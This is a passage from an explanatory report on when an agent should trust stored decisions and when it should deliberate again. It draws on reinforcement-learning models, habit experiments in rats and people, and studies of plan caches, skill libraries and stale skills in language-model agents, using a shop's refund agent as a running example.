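Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both kinds of change in a maze. In one test, the agent explored at random, then learned where a reward was by starting on that square. It could then take the shortest route there from the entrance without further practice. In another test, a barrier blocked the agent's usual route, and the agent encountered it only from the neighboring square. Back at the start, the agent still headed for the barrier because it had corrected its predictions only for that square. Russek and colleagues found no settings that let this version pass the barrier test.

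They also tried recomputing $M$ from an up-to-date map before each decision. This solved the barrier problem but not some others. When a larger reward appeared in a part of the maze that the agent had learned to avoid, its predictions were still based on avoiding that part.

Storing expected consequences along with a decision would therefore help when a shop's aims change. It wouldn't help when the refund limit drops from $50 to $20, even if the agent heavily penalizes unauthorized spending. The lower limit changes the transitions, because a $35 payment that used to lead to an authorized refund now leads to an unauthorized one.

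### Refreshing stored values offline

Another remedy keeps the stored values but updates them between decisions. Sutton calls this design Dyna in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. After each real action, the agent updates its stored values and its model of the world. It then picks situations and actions, uses the model to predict what would happen, and updates the stored values as though the predicted results were real. When the agent has to act, it looks up the answer. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes the learning as a way of compiling the results of planning.

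In the earlier example, nine simulated tries overnight would bring the stored value from 10 to 3.9 without any bad outcomes in the real world. But this only works if the model includes the new outcome. Some versions of Dyna replay recorded experiences instead of using a model, and replaying records from before the change would push the value back toward 10.

Sutton tested how well Dyna copes with change, using ten simulated steps for every real one. Three versions learned a short path through a maze. After 1,000 steps Sutton blocked the path and opened a longer one. The two versions that stored a value for each action reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps, while an older design earned almost nothing further. In another maze, the agents learned a long path, and after 3,000 steps Sutton opened a shortcut without blocking the old route. Only one version found it. That version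 added a bonus to the reward for each action:

$$\text{bonus} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action in that situation, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the bonus is 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 10,000, so the agent eventually tries the action again. The other agents never found the shortcut because the old route still worked, and simulating with an outdated model could not have revealed the change.

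The shop's new policy is like the shortcut because the agent's old routine never leads it to read the document. A bonus for rereading the policy that grows with the time since the last reading would eventually bring the agent back to it. Rereading is also much safer than trying an unfamiliar payment. However, Sutton's exploring agent earned slightly less reward than the others until the shortcut opened, and in a world that never changed it would eventually do worse than the same design without the bonus.

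Replay also needs enough time. In one of Russek and colleagues' tests, the agent drew 10,000 samples from memory to adjust to a new reward. With too little replay, ordinary Dyna performs no better than a model-free agent. A version that uses replay to update a successor representation degrades less, because it can still adapt to changed rewards.

### Deciding when to plan

An agent that can both look up stored values and plan by tree search needs a way to choose between them. Daw and colleagues propose that each system tracks its own uncertainty, and that the more certain one sets the value of each action. Early in training, tree search is more certain because it can apply each new experience to every action at once. Stored values become more certain with practice, while each extra step of search adds some computational error. In their simulations, stored values therefore came to control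 a well-practiced action two steps from the reward. Tree search kept control of actions right next to the reward, and of a more complex task with two actions and two rewards. On this view habits are consistent with rational choice, because both systems pursue the same ends and each takes over where it is likely to be more accurate.

A cached value can be both highly certain and stale, which is a safety risk. In Daw and colleagues' model, both systems gradually discount old experience to allow for change, so neither becomes completely certain. But the discounting reflects how much change the agent expects in general, so editing the refund policy this morning doesn't make a value built on a thousand successful refunds any less certain.

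Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that in this account the planner runs all the time, even when the habit system is in control. Relying on habit would then save no time, and it would save an AI agent no money. They propose that the agent decides whether to plan before it starts planning, by comparing the value of better information with what it would lose by delaying.

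In their model, the habit system stores a range of possible values for each action and the probability of each value. Learning an action's true value is useful only if it would change the choice, which happens when the apparent best action turns out worse than the runner-up or another action turns out better than the apparent best. They call the average gain over all the possibilities the value of perfect information. The reward lost to delay is the agent's average reward per second multiplied by the time planning takes.

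For example, suppose the action that looks best has a 90% chance of being worth 11 and a 10% chance of being worth 1, and the alternative is worth 4. Planning helps only if the first action is worth 1, when switching gains 3, so perfect information is worth $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. If the agent earns 0.1 per second, planning for two seconds gives up 0.2 and is worthwhile, but planning for five gives up 0.5 and isn't. So an agent plans less when it is earning more, and it stops checking soonest where one option looks clearly best.

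Keramati and colleagues simulated an animal pressing a lever for food that later became worthless. When the food lost its value after 40 rewarded trials, the animal was still planning and responded immediately. When this happened after 240 trials, the animal had stopped planning and kept pressing. It began to plan again only after a run of unrewarded presses had lowered both its average reward and the gap between its stored values.

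This method estimates the benefit of planning entirely from the habit system. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate therefore doesn't change when somebody tells the agent something that only its planner can use. A memo about the new refund limit is this kind of information. Keramati and colleagues also assume that the planner always has perfect information, which they consider reasonable for most of the experiments they model but not for the very start of a new task.

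### When thinking again is worth the cost

The same comparison yields a simple rule for any stored decision. Let $p$ be the chance that the decision is now wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is, and $c$ the cost of deliberating. Reusing the decision has an expected cost of $pL$. Deliberating costs $c$ and, if it always finds the right action, nothing more. The agent should therefore deliberate again when:

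$$pL > c$$

Suppose deliberation costs $0.50 and the stored decision has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Reuse is the better choice if a mistake would cost less than $500, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of deliberation. The expected loss is $0.20 if a mistake would cost $200, and $20 if it would cost $20,000. An agent that ignores the stakes when deciding whether to reuse a decision will therefore waste money on small cases or take bad risks on large ones.

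The loss is easy to underestimate. A stale rule is wrong for every request it covers until somebody corrects it, and one round of deliberation could correct it for all of them. In the $200 case, reuse looks better than deliberating when each use is considered alone, but the expected loss over three uses is $0.60, which is more than the cost of deliberating once. Customers may also bear the losses from mistakes while the developer pays for the deliberation. A developer who counts only its own losses will then deliberate too rarely.

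The rule also assumes that fresh deliberation would catch the error. If deliberation itself goes wrong with probability $e$, at the same cost per mistake, the condition becomes:

$$(p - e)\,L > c$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and $e$ is 1%, a fresh decision is ten times as likely to be wrong as the stored one, so replacing the stored decision with it is a mistake however high the stakes. When the stakes are high, it may still make sense to deliberate again and ask a person whenever the two answers differ.

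Finally, the agent has to know $p$, which changes with time. Suppose the refund policy has a 0.1% chance of changing on any given day, and nothing alerts the agent to a change. The chance that the policy has changed since the agent last read it is 0.1% after one day, about 3% after 30 days and 31% after a year. If a wrong decision loses $200 and deliberating costs $0.50, the threshold is 0.25%, and $p$ passes it on the third day. An agent that estimated $p$ from its own record would find a year of accepted payments and satisfied customers, and would put $p$ close to zero.

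## Experiments on habits in animals and people

Watching an action isn't enough to tell whether it is a habit. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or it may be pressing because pressing that lever has paid off before. As long as the rat stays hungry, it behaves the same way in both cases. Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a way to find out, the outcome devaluation test. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

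1. Train. The rat learns that pressing the lever earns food pellets.
2. Devalue. In its home cage, away from the lever, the rat eats pellets until it is full, or eats some and then becomes sick from a drug.
3. Test without feedback. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

If a rat presses a lever in order to get food pellets, it will press less once those pellets are no longer good than a rat whose pellets still are. If it presses just as much as the other rat, the action is a habit.

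The test works only if the lever delivers no pellets in step 3. If pellets still came, the rat would press, taste a pellet that now disgusts it, and gradually stop, but so would a model-free agent. Without pellets, the rat can press less from the start only by combining two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets make it sick. Every rat eventually stops pressing a lever that delivers nothing, so experimenters need to compare these rats with others whose pellets kept their value.

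### Practice, reward schedules and brain damage in rats

In experiments Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less once pellets made them sick. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as often as rats with no aversion to the pellets. The 500-pellet rats had more evidence than the 100-pellet rats that pressing produced pellets, but they made less use of it.

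The timing of rewards also affects how sensitive rats are to devaluation. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast eats twice as often. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and extra presses earn almost nothing. De Wit and colleagues note that interval schedules make rats less sensitive to devaluation. A common explanation is that these rats rarely experience a link between how much they press and how much food they get. By contrast, rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed goal-directed even after a great deal of practice.

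Researchers can remove one kind of control and leave the other by damaging particular parts of the brain. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) did this with the prelimbic and infralimbic areas, two neighboring parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* reports that prelimbic damage made rats insensitive to devaluation however little training they had received, while infralimbic damage kept them sensitive however much they had received. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) studied the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* reports that rats with damage to the outer part of the striatum remained goal-directed after extended training, while those with damage to the inner part formed habits early.

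These results are hard to explain if a habit is just weak planning, because then no brain injury should keep a heavily trained rat flexible. Coutureau and Killcross also temporarily switched off the infralimbic area in rats that had already formed a habit, and the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Long practice had stopped the rats from using what they knew about the lever, but hadn't erased that knowledge.

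### Does practice do the same to people?

In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported that longer training makes people's actions more habitual. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the keys, which now earned nothing. The three-day group cut back less on pressing for the unwanted snack than the one-day group. Activity in the posterior putamen, part of the human counterpart of the outer striatum in rats, rose with practice.

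De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. In the last two, they copied the snack task as closely as possible.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
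| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

None of these experiments showed that longer training produced stronger habits. In the shock task, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the volunteer. Responses to the cue for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected. In the noise task, the effect of training came close to statistical significance, but the people with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least. In the coin and snack tasks, the data were about four times as likely if training length had no effect on flexibility as if it had one.

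The samples were larger than the original one, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance differences among a few volunteers. In all five experiments, people kept responding somewhat for worthless outcomes, especially snacks. This may have been habit, but it didn't increase with practice.

One possible explanation is that the instructions differed. De Wit and colleagues told their snack volunteers every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they didn't want more of a snack. Tricomi gave that instruction only on the first day, so her one-day group heard it shortly before the test, while her three-day group had heard it two days earlier. Her result might therefore reflect people forgetting the instruction rather than the effect of more practice. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor. They also mention the scanner, which is noisy and perhaps stressful, and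 the possibility that a few days of training is too short. In one diary study, people took an average of 66 days to form a habit, ranging from 18 to 254.

*The evaluation of devaluation* raises a different problem, which is that the devaluation step may not fully work. A volunteer who still wants the snack a little will then keep pressing for it, and the experimenter will mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. The paper therefore gives reason to doubt some positive results as well as some negative ones.

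Longer training did produce habits in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which used a phone game that people played in their daily lives. However, the more engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, so repetition alone can't explain who formed a habit. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an effect of overtraining within a single session of about an hour, but its first version had to exclude about half the participants, and nobody has compared its results with those of other habit tests.

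### Habits that appear only in a hurry

De Wit and colleagues also suggest that healthy people do form habits but easily override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found evidence for this by giving people too little time to override their habits. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes their experiment, in which volunteers learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. Some practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, others for about 40. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. When people had to respond quickly, those who had practiced longer pressed the old key more often than the others. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups didn't differ.

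Hardwick's task changed the correct action, not the value of the outcome, and this difference matters. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same training, 1,440 trials over six days, and then the same time pressure. In the test, one group of 28 participants had to use new responses for some stimuli. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right on 89% of the unchanged trials but only 64% of the changed ones. With 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, their rate of old responses was 28 percentage points lower.

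The other group, of 29, learned that one of two outcomes was now worthless and that they shouldn't respond to stimuli that led to it. Even with the least time to respond, they held back on about 83% of those trials. Errors rose slightly with more time, largely because two people responded against the instructions. After Rafei and colleagues allowed for a general tendency not to respond when rushed, more time helped a little, but far less than in the group with new responses. When rushed, people may find it easier to hold back than to replace one action with another. Since everyone trained for six days, the experiment can't show whether practice caused the errors.

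It does suggest another way practice might do harm. At the start, volunteers in the devaluation group correctly matched stimuli to outcomes 93% of the time. After six days this fell to 79%, although they still chose the right response on about 96% of training trials. Excluding two people who ignored the instructions, those who remembered the outcomes less well also distinguished less between valuable and worthless outcomes. The first test came right after volunteers had seen the pairs, so ordinary forgetting could explain the drop. Whatever the cause, they had kept the rule but partly lost the reason for it, much as the shop's agent did when it stored its refund limit.

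### Changed rewards, changed routes and practiced methods

People also adapt to some changes better than others. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) had volunteers learn two chains of states, one ending in a large reward and the other in a small one. The volunteers then practiced only the later parts of the chains, after one of two changes. In one condition, the rewards at the ends had been swapped. In the other, the rewards stayed in place, but the middle of each chain now led to the end of the other. Finally, the volunteers chose between the two starting points. In both conditions, the right choice was now the one that had originally led to the small reward.

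A model-free learner would make the old choice in both conditions, because it hasn't been back to the starting points since the change. A full planner would switch in both. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, points out that any mixture of the two would also treat the conditions alike. A learner that relied on the successor representation would switch only when the rewards changed. People sometimes switched in both conditions, but did so more often after a change in rewards than after a change in routes. This suggests that they combine stored predictions with some planning or replay. A lower refund limit is like the change in routes, which people handled worse.

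Luchins (1942) studied a stored method rather than a stored response. In one problem, people had to measure out 100 quarts using jars that held 21, 127 and 3 quarts. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 quarts once and 3 quarts twice. After several problems like this, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and asked for 20. Both the practiced method, $49 - 23 - 3 - 3$, and the shorter $23 - 3$ give 20. Most people who had practiced the long method used it, while people without the practice nearly always found the short one.

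In another problem, the jars held 28, 76 and 3 quarts and the target was 25. The practiced method gives 42, and only $28 - 3$ works. Many practiced solvers failed this simple problem, even though they could see that their method gave the wrong answer. So solvers can notice that a stored method has failed and still not find a better one. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) adapts the idea to language models, using arithmetic problems with and without a shortcut and varying their order. It tests only six problems per condition, so one changed answer moves an accuracy score by 17 percentage points.

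### Has anyone tested an AI agent for habits?

Language-model agents keep their decisions in text and in weights, and practice may not affect them as it affects a rat. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) examined how well researchers have supported such comparisons. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced a comparable state in one. A language model coded the studies, and a model from another developer agreed with its classification of 41.

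The main concern is that language models are trained on text about people, so a model that gives anxious answers after a story about an ambush may be continuing the text as a human author would. Schulz and Scheuber checked this for one published experiment, in which GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after trauma stories and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the size of both changes for a human reader. Among the 43 studies, none of those on machines trained on text had run a test to exclude this explanation. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but none was conclusive. Experiments on habits face the same problem, since a model told that it has done something 10,000 times may imitate what people write about habits.

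Schulz and Scheuber describe how a devaluation test for a machine could work. An agent learns from rewards which response to give to each cue. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent so or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and tests both copies without feedback. Another copy gets no training and only reads the training history. If it behaves the same way as the trained copies, reading the history alone could have produced the result.

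The test was designed to compare two explanations of compulsive behavior in people, which would also call for different repairs in an AI agent. If the agent's habits have grown too strong, it should persist in a response only after long training and should still know which outcome each response earns. Disabling the pathway from cue to response should make it flexible again. If the agent instead has a weak grasp of outcomes, it should persist even after short training, do badly on questions about outcomes, and stay inflexible even with that pathway disabled. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder fitted the second explanation in one respect. They learned the responses as well as other people did but knew less about which outcome each one earned.

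Disabling the pathway is the most informative step because it changes the agent's behavior without changing its input. It is also the hardest, because it requires researchers to distinguish habits from planning inside the agent's network.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an outcome devaluation test, the standard test for habits, on a language-model agent. Researchers who call such an agent's behavior habitual are drawing an analogy that has not yet been tested this way.

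*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how long people and five models stick with a goal that has stopped being the best one. In a 300-round fishing game, players fill nets with crab, octopus or fish. Each net holds only one kind, so switching to another kind empties it. The amounts on offer drift and sometimes jump, which can make it worth starting again. Molinaro and colleagues measured persistence by how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would score 0.

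| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it switched too rarely to receive a score. It never changed its catch in 30 of 40 games, and changed it once in each of the other ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B didn't differ reliably from people in persistence, although Gemini may have seen the public human data in training. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the differences among the tested models are a reason not to generalize about language models as a group.

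The fishing game isn't a devaluation test, because players see the current offers and the results of their choices in every round, and nobody varied how much they had practiced. A model could also persist because it reasoned badly about what it would lose by switching. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, acknowledge a similar problem with one of their measures, which counts how many times a model remeasures a block. Language models can get stuck repeating an output, so a high count may mean either that the model was diligent or that it was stuck in a loop.

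*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a pattern closer to the one devaluation is meant to detect. In its tests, an agent pursues one goal and then has to switch to another. Most models correctly identified the new goal but failed to keep to it. When the new goal reversed the old one, GPT and Gemini models adapted much better than standard Qwen and Claude models. An agent that can state its current goal while acting on an old one resembles a rat that knows the food is bad and presses the lever anyway. But the model's prompt still contained the old behavior, so the model may have been continuing that pattern rather than acting on a stored habit.

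Other designs let the agent learn from new results. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes training a model to prefer one object in a maze, then reversing the rewards and training it again. A change of preference would show that the model can relearn, which even a model-free agent can do. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies small models that must give up a familiar action, but only after they have seen it fail.

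A safety test could be simpler than the one Schulz and Scheuber propose, because the shop only needs to know whether its agent persists, not whether that persistence has the same cause as a human compulsion. The shop could let one copy of the agent handle 20 small refunds and another 2,000, with ratings after each, and then tell both that it no longer wants to settle small claims quickly. Both copies would then face new $35 requests in a sandbox, with no ratings or customer responses. Other copies with the same practice but no change of aim would show how often the agent normally pays. Each copy would need many runs to allow for random variation. The shop could also ask each copy what the shop now wants, since an agent that missed the change needs a different fix from one that knows about it and still pays. The shop should run the test both with room to reason and with a tight limit on output,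 in case its agent, like Hardwick's volunteers, falls back on the old response only when it has to hurry.

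## Experiments on stored plans and skills: savings, and failures after a change

Reusing stored plans can save an agent's operator a lot of money with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested their plan cache on five sets of tasks, including questions about company finances, competition math and multi-step problems that require tools. On average, the cache cut costs by 50.31% and waiting time by 27.28%. Accuracy was 96.61% of what it was when a large planner wrote every plan.

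The cache extracts a template from a successful run, matches it to later requests by an exact keyword, and has a small model adapt it to the new case. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the extraction and gave the small model the complete log of an earlier run, accuracy on the finance questions fell from 85.5% to 72%, and the cost rose slightly. The small model could not use a long, unedited record well. When they instead reused answers to requests with a similar meaning, the system often matched requests that were only superficially similar, and accuracy fell sharply. Extracting the keywords and templates added only about 1% to the total cost.

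The tasks came from fixed benchmarks, in which no rule changes between storing a template and reusing it. The results therefore apply to stored plans that are still right.

Agents that share a space with other agents can't count on that. Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026), in *AgenticCache*, built a plan cache for simulated robots that carry objects, cook and assemble puzzles together. The next plan is often predictable in this kind of work. After picking up an object, for example, an agent put it into a container 59.7% of the time. The cache stores pairs of consecutive plans, along with the circumstances in which each pair has occurred, such as how many objects the agent was holding. When the agent finishes a plan, the cache rules out pairs that don't fit the current circumstances and scores the rest:

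$$S = C \times \frac{N_{\text{conf}}}{N_{\text{cand}}}$$

Here $C$ is how often the second plan has followed the first, $N_{\text{cand}}$ is how often it has been a candidate, and $N_{\text{conf}}$ is how often a language model later confirmed it as the right choice. A plan that has followed 20 times but was confirmed in only 3 of 10 cases scores 6. It ranks below a plan that has followed 10 times and was confirmed in 9 of 10 cases, which scores 9.

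The agent acts on the winning plan immediately while the language model generates its own plan in the background. If the two plans differ, the cache lowers the count for that pair and the agent switches to the model's plan without finishing the old one. Across four benchmarks and three sizes of GPT-5, this method cut running time by 65% and token use by 50%, and raised the success rate by an average of 22 points. Two of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model account for two-thirds of that rise, both on a puzzle game at which the smaller models had done badly without the cache. With the full GPT-5, the success rate rose by less than two points on average.

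Kim and colleagues also ran the cache without the background model, on a task of moving objects around a house. This frozen cache succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the complete system. A cached plan to pick up an object fails, for instance, if another agent has already taken it. Updating the cache for next time accounted for about 12 percentage points of the difference, and replacing the plan in progress accounted for about 35.

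The checks happen after the agent has started to act, though. A robot can put down the wrong pan, but a support agent can't easily recover a refund it has paid.

### Skills written by people and by models

Skills contain more detailed guidance than plan templates, and they can improve an agent's work as well as speed it up. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 tasks in fields from finance to cybersecurity and checked the results with automatic tests. They used 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and files. Each combination tried every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills. Contributors had written these skills or taken them from public collections, and reviewers had checked them. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

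Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate instead. In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills for a task and then attempted the task with only those. Its pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Li and colleagues found three reasons in the records of these runs: some agents never opened the skills they had written, writing the skills took effort away from the task, and some skills were wrong but written with confidence.

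*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports results from the benchmark's first version, in which curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written skills made almost no difference, lowering them by 1.3 points. As *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, the tasks changed between versions, so the newer version's lower figure for self-written skills doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing them.

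Models can write useful skills from logs of successful runs. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) condensed the logs of five earlier runs into a skill and varied how many of the five had succeeded. Across all six pairings of two agents with three benchmarks, agents did better with a skill based on five successes than with no skill, and worse with one based on five failures. On one set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded 59% of the time without a skill, 75% with a skill drawn from successes and 52% with one drawn from failures. An agent that mistakes its failures for successes would therefore store skills that make it perform worse.

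Even reviewed skills can do harm, and pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had curated skills. The largest drop, 7.4 points, was only four runs out of 54, so some of these drops may be chance. But when Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skills, they found the same faults repeatedly. Some skills prescribed a needlessly complicated method, some replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by itself, and some sent it to a tool it couldn't repair when something went wrong. These skills presented one correct method without explaining when it applied or what to do if it failed.

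Adding every exception to a skill may not solve this. Standard-length skills added 21.5 points and compact ones 19, but the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. The shop in the refund example would have to choose which exceptions are worth including, and the one for gift cards probably is.

### Is a reviewed procedure safer than fresh reasoning?

The good results for curated skills suggest an argument that reuse can make an agent safer. People can test a procedure, look for exceptions and approve it before it affects any customers. They can't review fresh reasoning in advance, because the agent produces it for each request and may reason differently each time. A customer with a moving story may also sway an agent more easily when it is thinking the case through than when it is following a rule. When every case should be handled the same way, a payment that departs from the procedure is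 easy to spot.

Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared runs with and without skills and classified what the skills contributed. In 65.7% of cases, the skill mainly kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps and checks, while in only 4.5% it mainly supplied missing facts. Agents with skills also made fewer mistakes in setting up their software and formatting their results. But these results measure competence, and an agent can competently carry out an action it has no permission to take.

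Ding and colleagues argue that review matters more for skills than for other memories because a model can weigh a recalled fact against other evidence, whereas a recalled skill is an action, and misusing it has consequences through the agent's tools. They recommend that developers test a skill and limit its scope before reuse, retire it when something replaces it, and undo it if it makes results worse.

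The argument assumes that the agent follows the procedure, but it might not if the skill is written in prose. Li and colleagues found that some harnesses acknowledged a skill's content but then didn't use it. A script would run the same way every time, but it might still do so after the limit had changed.

A reviewed procedure also concentrates the risk in the period after a change. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a month. Fresh reasoning gets 1% of them wrong, or 10 a month, and the reviewed rule gets 0.1% wrong, or one, so the rule prevents nine mistakes a month while the policy stays the same. If the limit then drops from $50 to $20, the rule gets about 30% of requests wrong, as in the earlier example, or 300 a month. That is 290 more than fresh reasoning would, so if nobody notices for a month, the extra mistakes cancel 32 months of benefit. A reviewed procedure is therefore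 safer only if somebody reviews it again soon after the policy changes.

### Do skill libraries get worse as they grow?

Adding a skill takes little effort, and public collections have grown quickly. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and just over two million a few months later, though the second count can include the same skill from more than one source.

In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can do worse with a skill library that grows unchecked than with no skills at all. On their account, the agent adds skills without testing whether they help. Near-duplicates and outdated skills then crowd out the useful ones when the agent searches the library. A bad skill misleads the agent but produces no error message, so the failure looks like the result of a hard task.

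Their experiment supports managing a skill library but doesn't show that growth alone causes the harm, because no version let the library grow without limit. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote skills based on its failures at 60 hard programming tasks, and they tested it on 40 others over 100 rounds. The standard system kept at most 50 skills and removed a skill after 100 uses if failures clearly outnumbered successes. With these rules, the pass rate rose from about 26% to 58%. Doubling the limit to 100 skills produced almost the same average gain, but results varied more between runs.

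Only one version got worse. It judged each skill after just 20 uses, discarded useful ones after a run of chance failures, and ended with two skills, which was too few. Its pass rate fell by 1.9 points, less than one task in 40.

Other experiments show that a large library makes it harder to find the right skill. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents used. Task success stayed about the same, partly because related skills could also help. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), however, reports that on 84 tasks, curated skills helped less when agents had to pick them out from distracting ones or retrieve them from a collection of 34,000.

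A related skill may be good enough for setting up software, but it is more dangerous for making a payment, as in the gift card example.

### Updating skills after a software release

A software release is a convenient test of stale skills because it comes with an exact record of what changed. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 105 releases of 57 public software projects. For each release, two models wrote skills for using the old version, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. Six agents then received these skills and the official patch, which lists every change to the project's files, and had 50 turns to update the skills.

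The skills were worth maintaining. On sample tasks from ten projects, GPT-5.4 scored 5.88 out of 10 with no help, 8.64 with the source code and 8.68 with only the skills. It used about 52,000 tokens per task with the skills and 273,000 with the code. Skills helped most on the projects where the model had scored lowest without help, which are probably also the projects where it would be least likely to notice an outdated skill.

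All 105 releases made part of the skill set obsolete, with a median of 92 stale lines. Duan and colleagues chose releases whose changes seemed likely to affect the skills, so the result may not hold for every software release.

They scored the agents on the old lines that each one deleted or rewrote. Recall is the share of stale lines that the agent changed, and precision is the share of its changes that affected stale lines. The F1 score combines the two:

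$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{stale lines changed}}{\text{all stale lines} + \text{all lines changed}}$$

Suppose 92 lines are stale and an agent changes 100 lines, 60 of them stale. Its recall is 65%, its precision is 60%, and its F1 score is $120/192$, or 62.5%. An agent that deleted everything would have perfect recall but low precision, because it would also remove valid guidance.

| Agent's model | F1 score | Affected files found | Lines changed per stale line | Changes to lines not marked stale |
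|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 95% | 1.01 | 24.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 95% | 1.01 | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 93% | 2.84 | 44.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 74% | 0.60 | 28.6% |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 53% | 0.42 | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 51% | 0.30 | 22.7% |

The agents made two main errors. The weaker agents missed many of the affected files and so left most of the stale lines in place. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of those lines. GPT-5.4 found most of the files but edited too broadly, changing almost three lines for every stale one.

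Leaving a stale line in place can lead an agent to do the wrong thing, while rewriting a valid line may do no harm unless it removes something important, such as a warning. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall of the six, at 74.6%, but it still left about a quarter of the stale lines untouched. Recall also counts a stale line as dealt with if the agent changed it at all, even if the replacement is wrong. Two models that graded the updated skills as a whole gave the best agent 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10.

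Duan and colleagues then took 20 of the hardest releases and told the agents which files contained stale lines. The average F1 score rose from 32.8% to 45.0%. The agents therefore struggled both to find the right files and to work out which statements in them the patch had made false.

Newer models may do better than these six. The experiment also didn't test whether agents make mistakes when they use the partly updated skills. But its agents had the advantage of a complete list of the changes, whereas a shop's support agent may not even learn that there is a new policy.

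### Noticing a change that nobody announces

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice when new information makes an old memory invalid without saying so. In one of their examples, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later asks for advice about a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change how an assistant plans the user's commute. The benchmark has 400 scenarios of this kind, with the two messages buried in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. Each scenario comes with three kinds of question:

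- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An ordinary request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week.

| Model | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
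|---|---|---|---|---|
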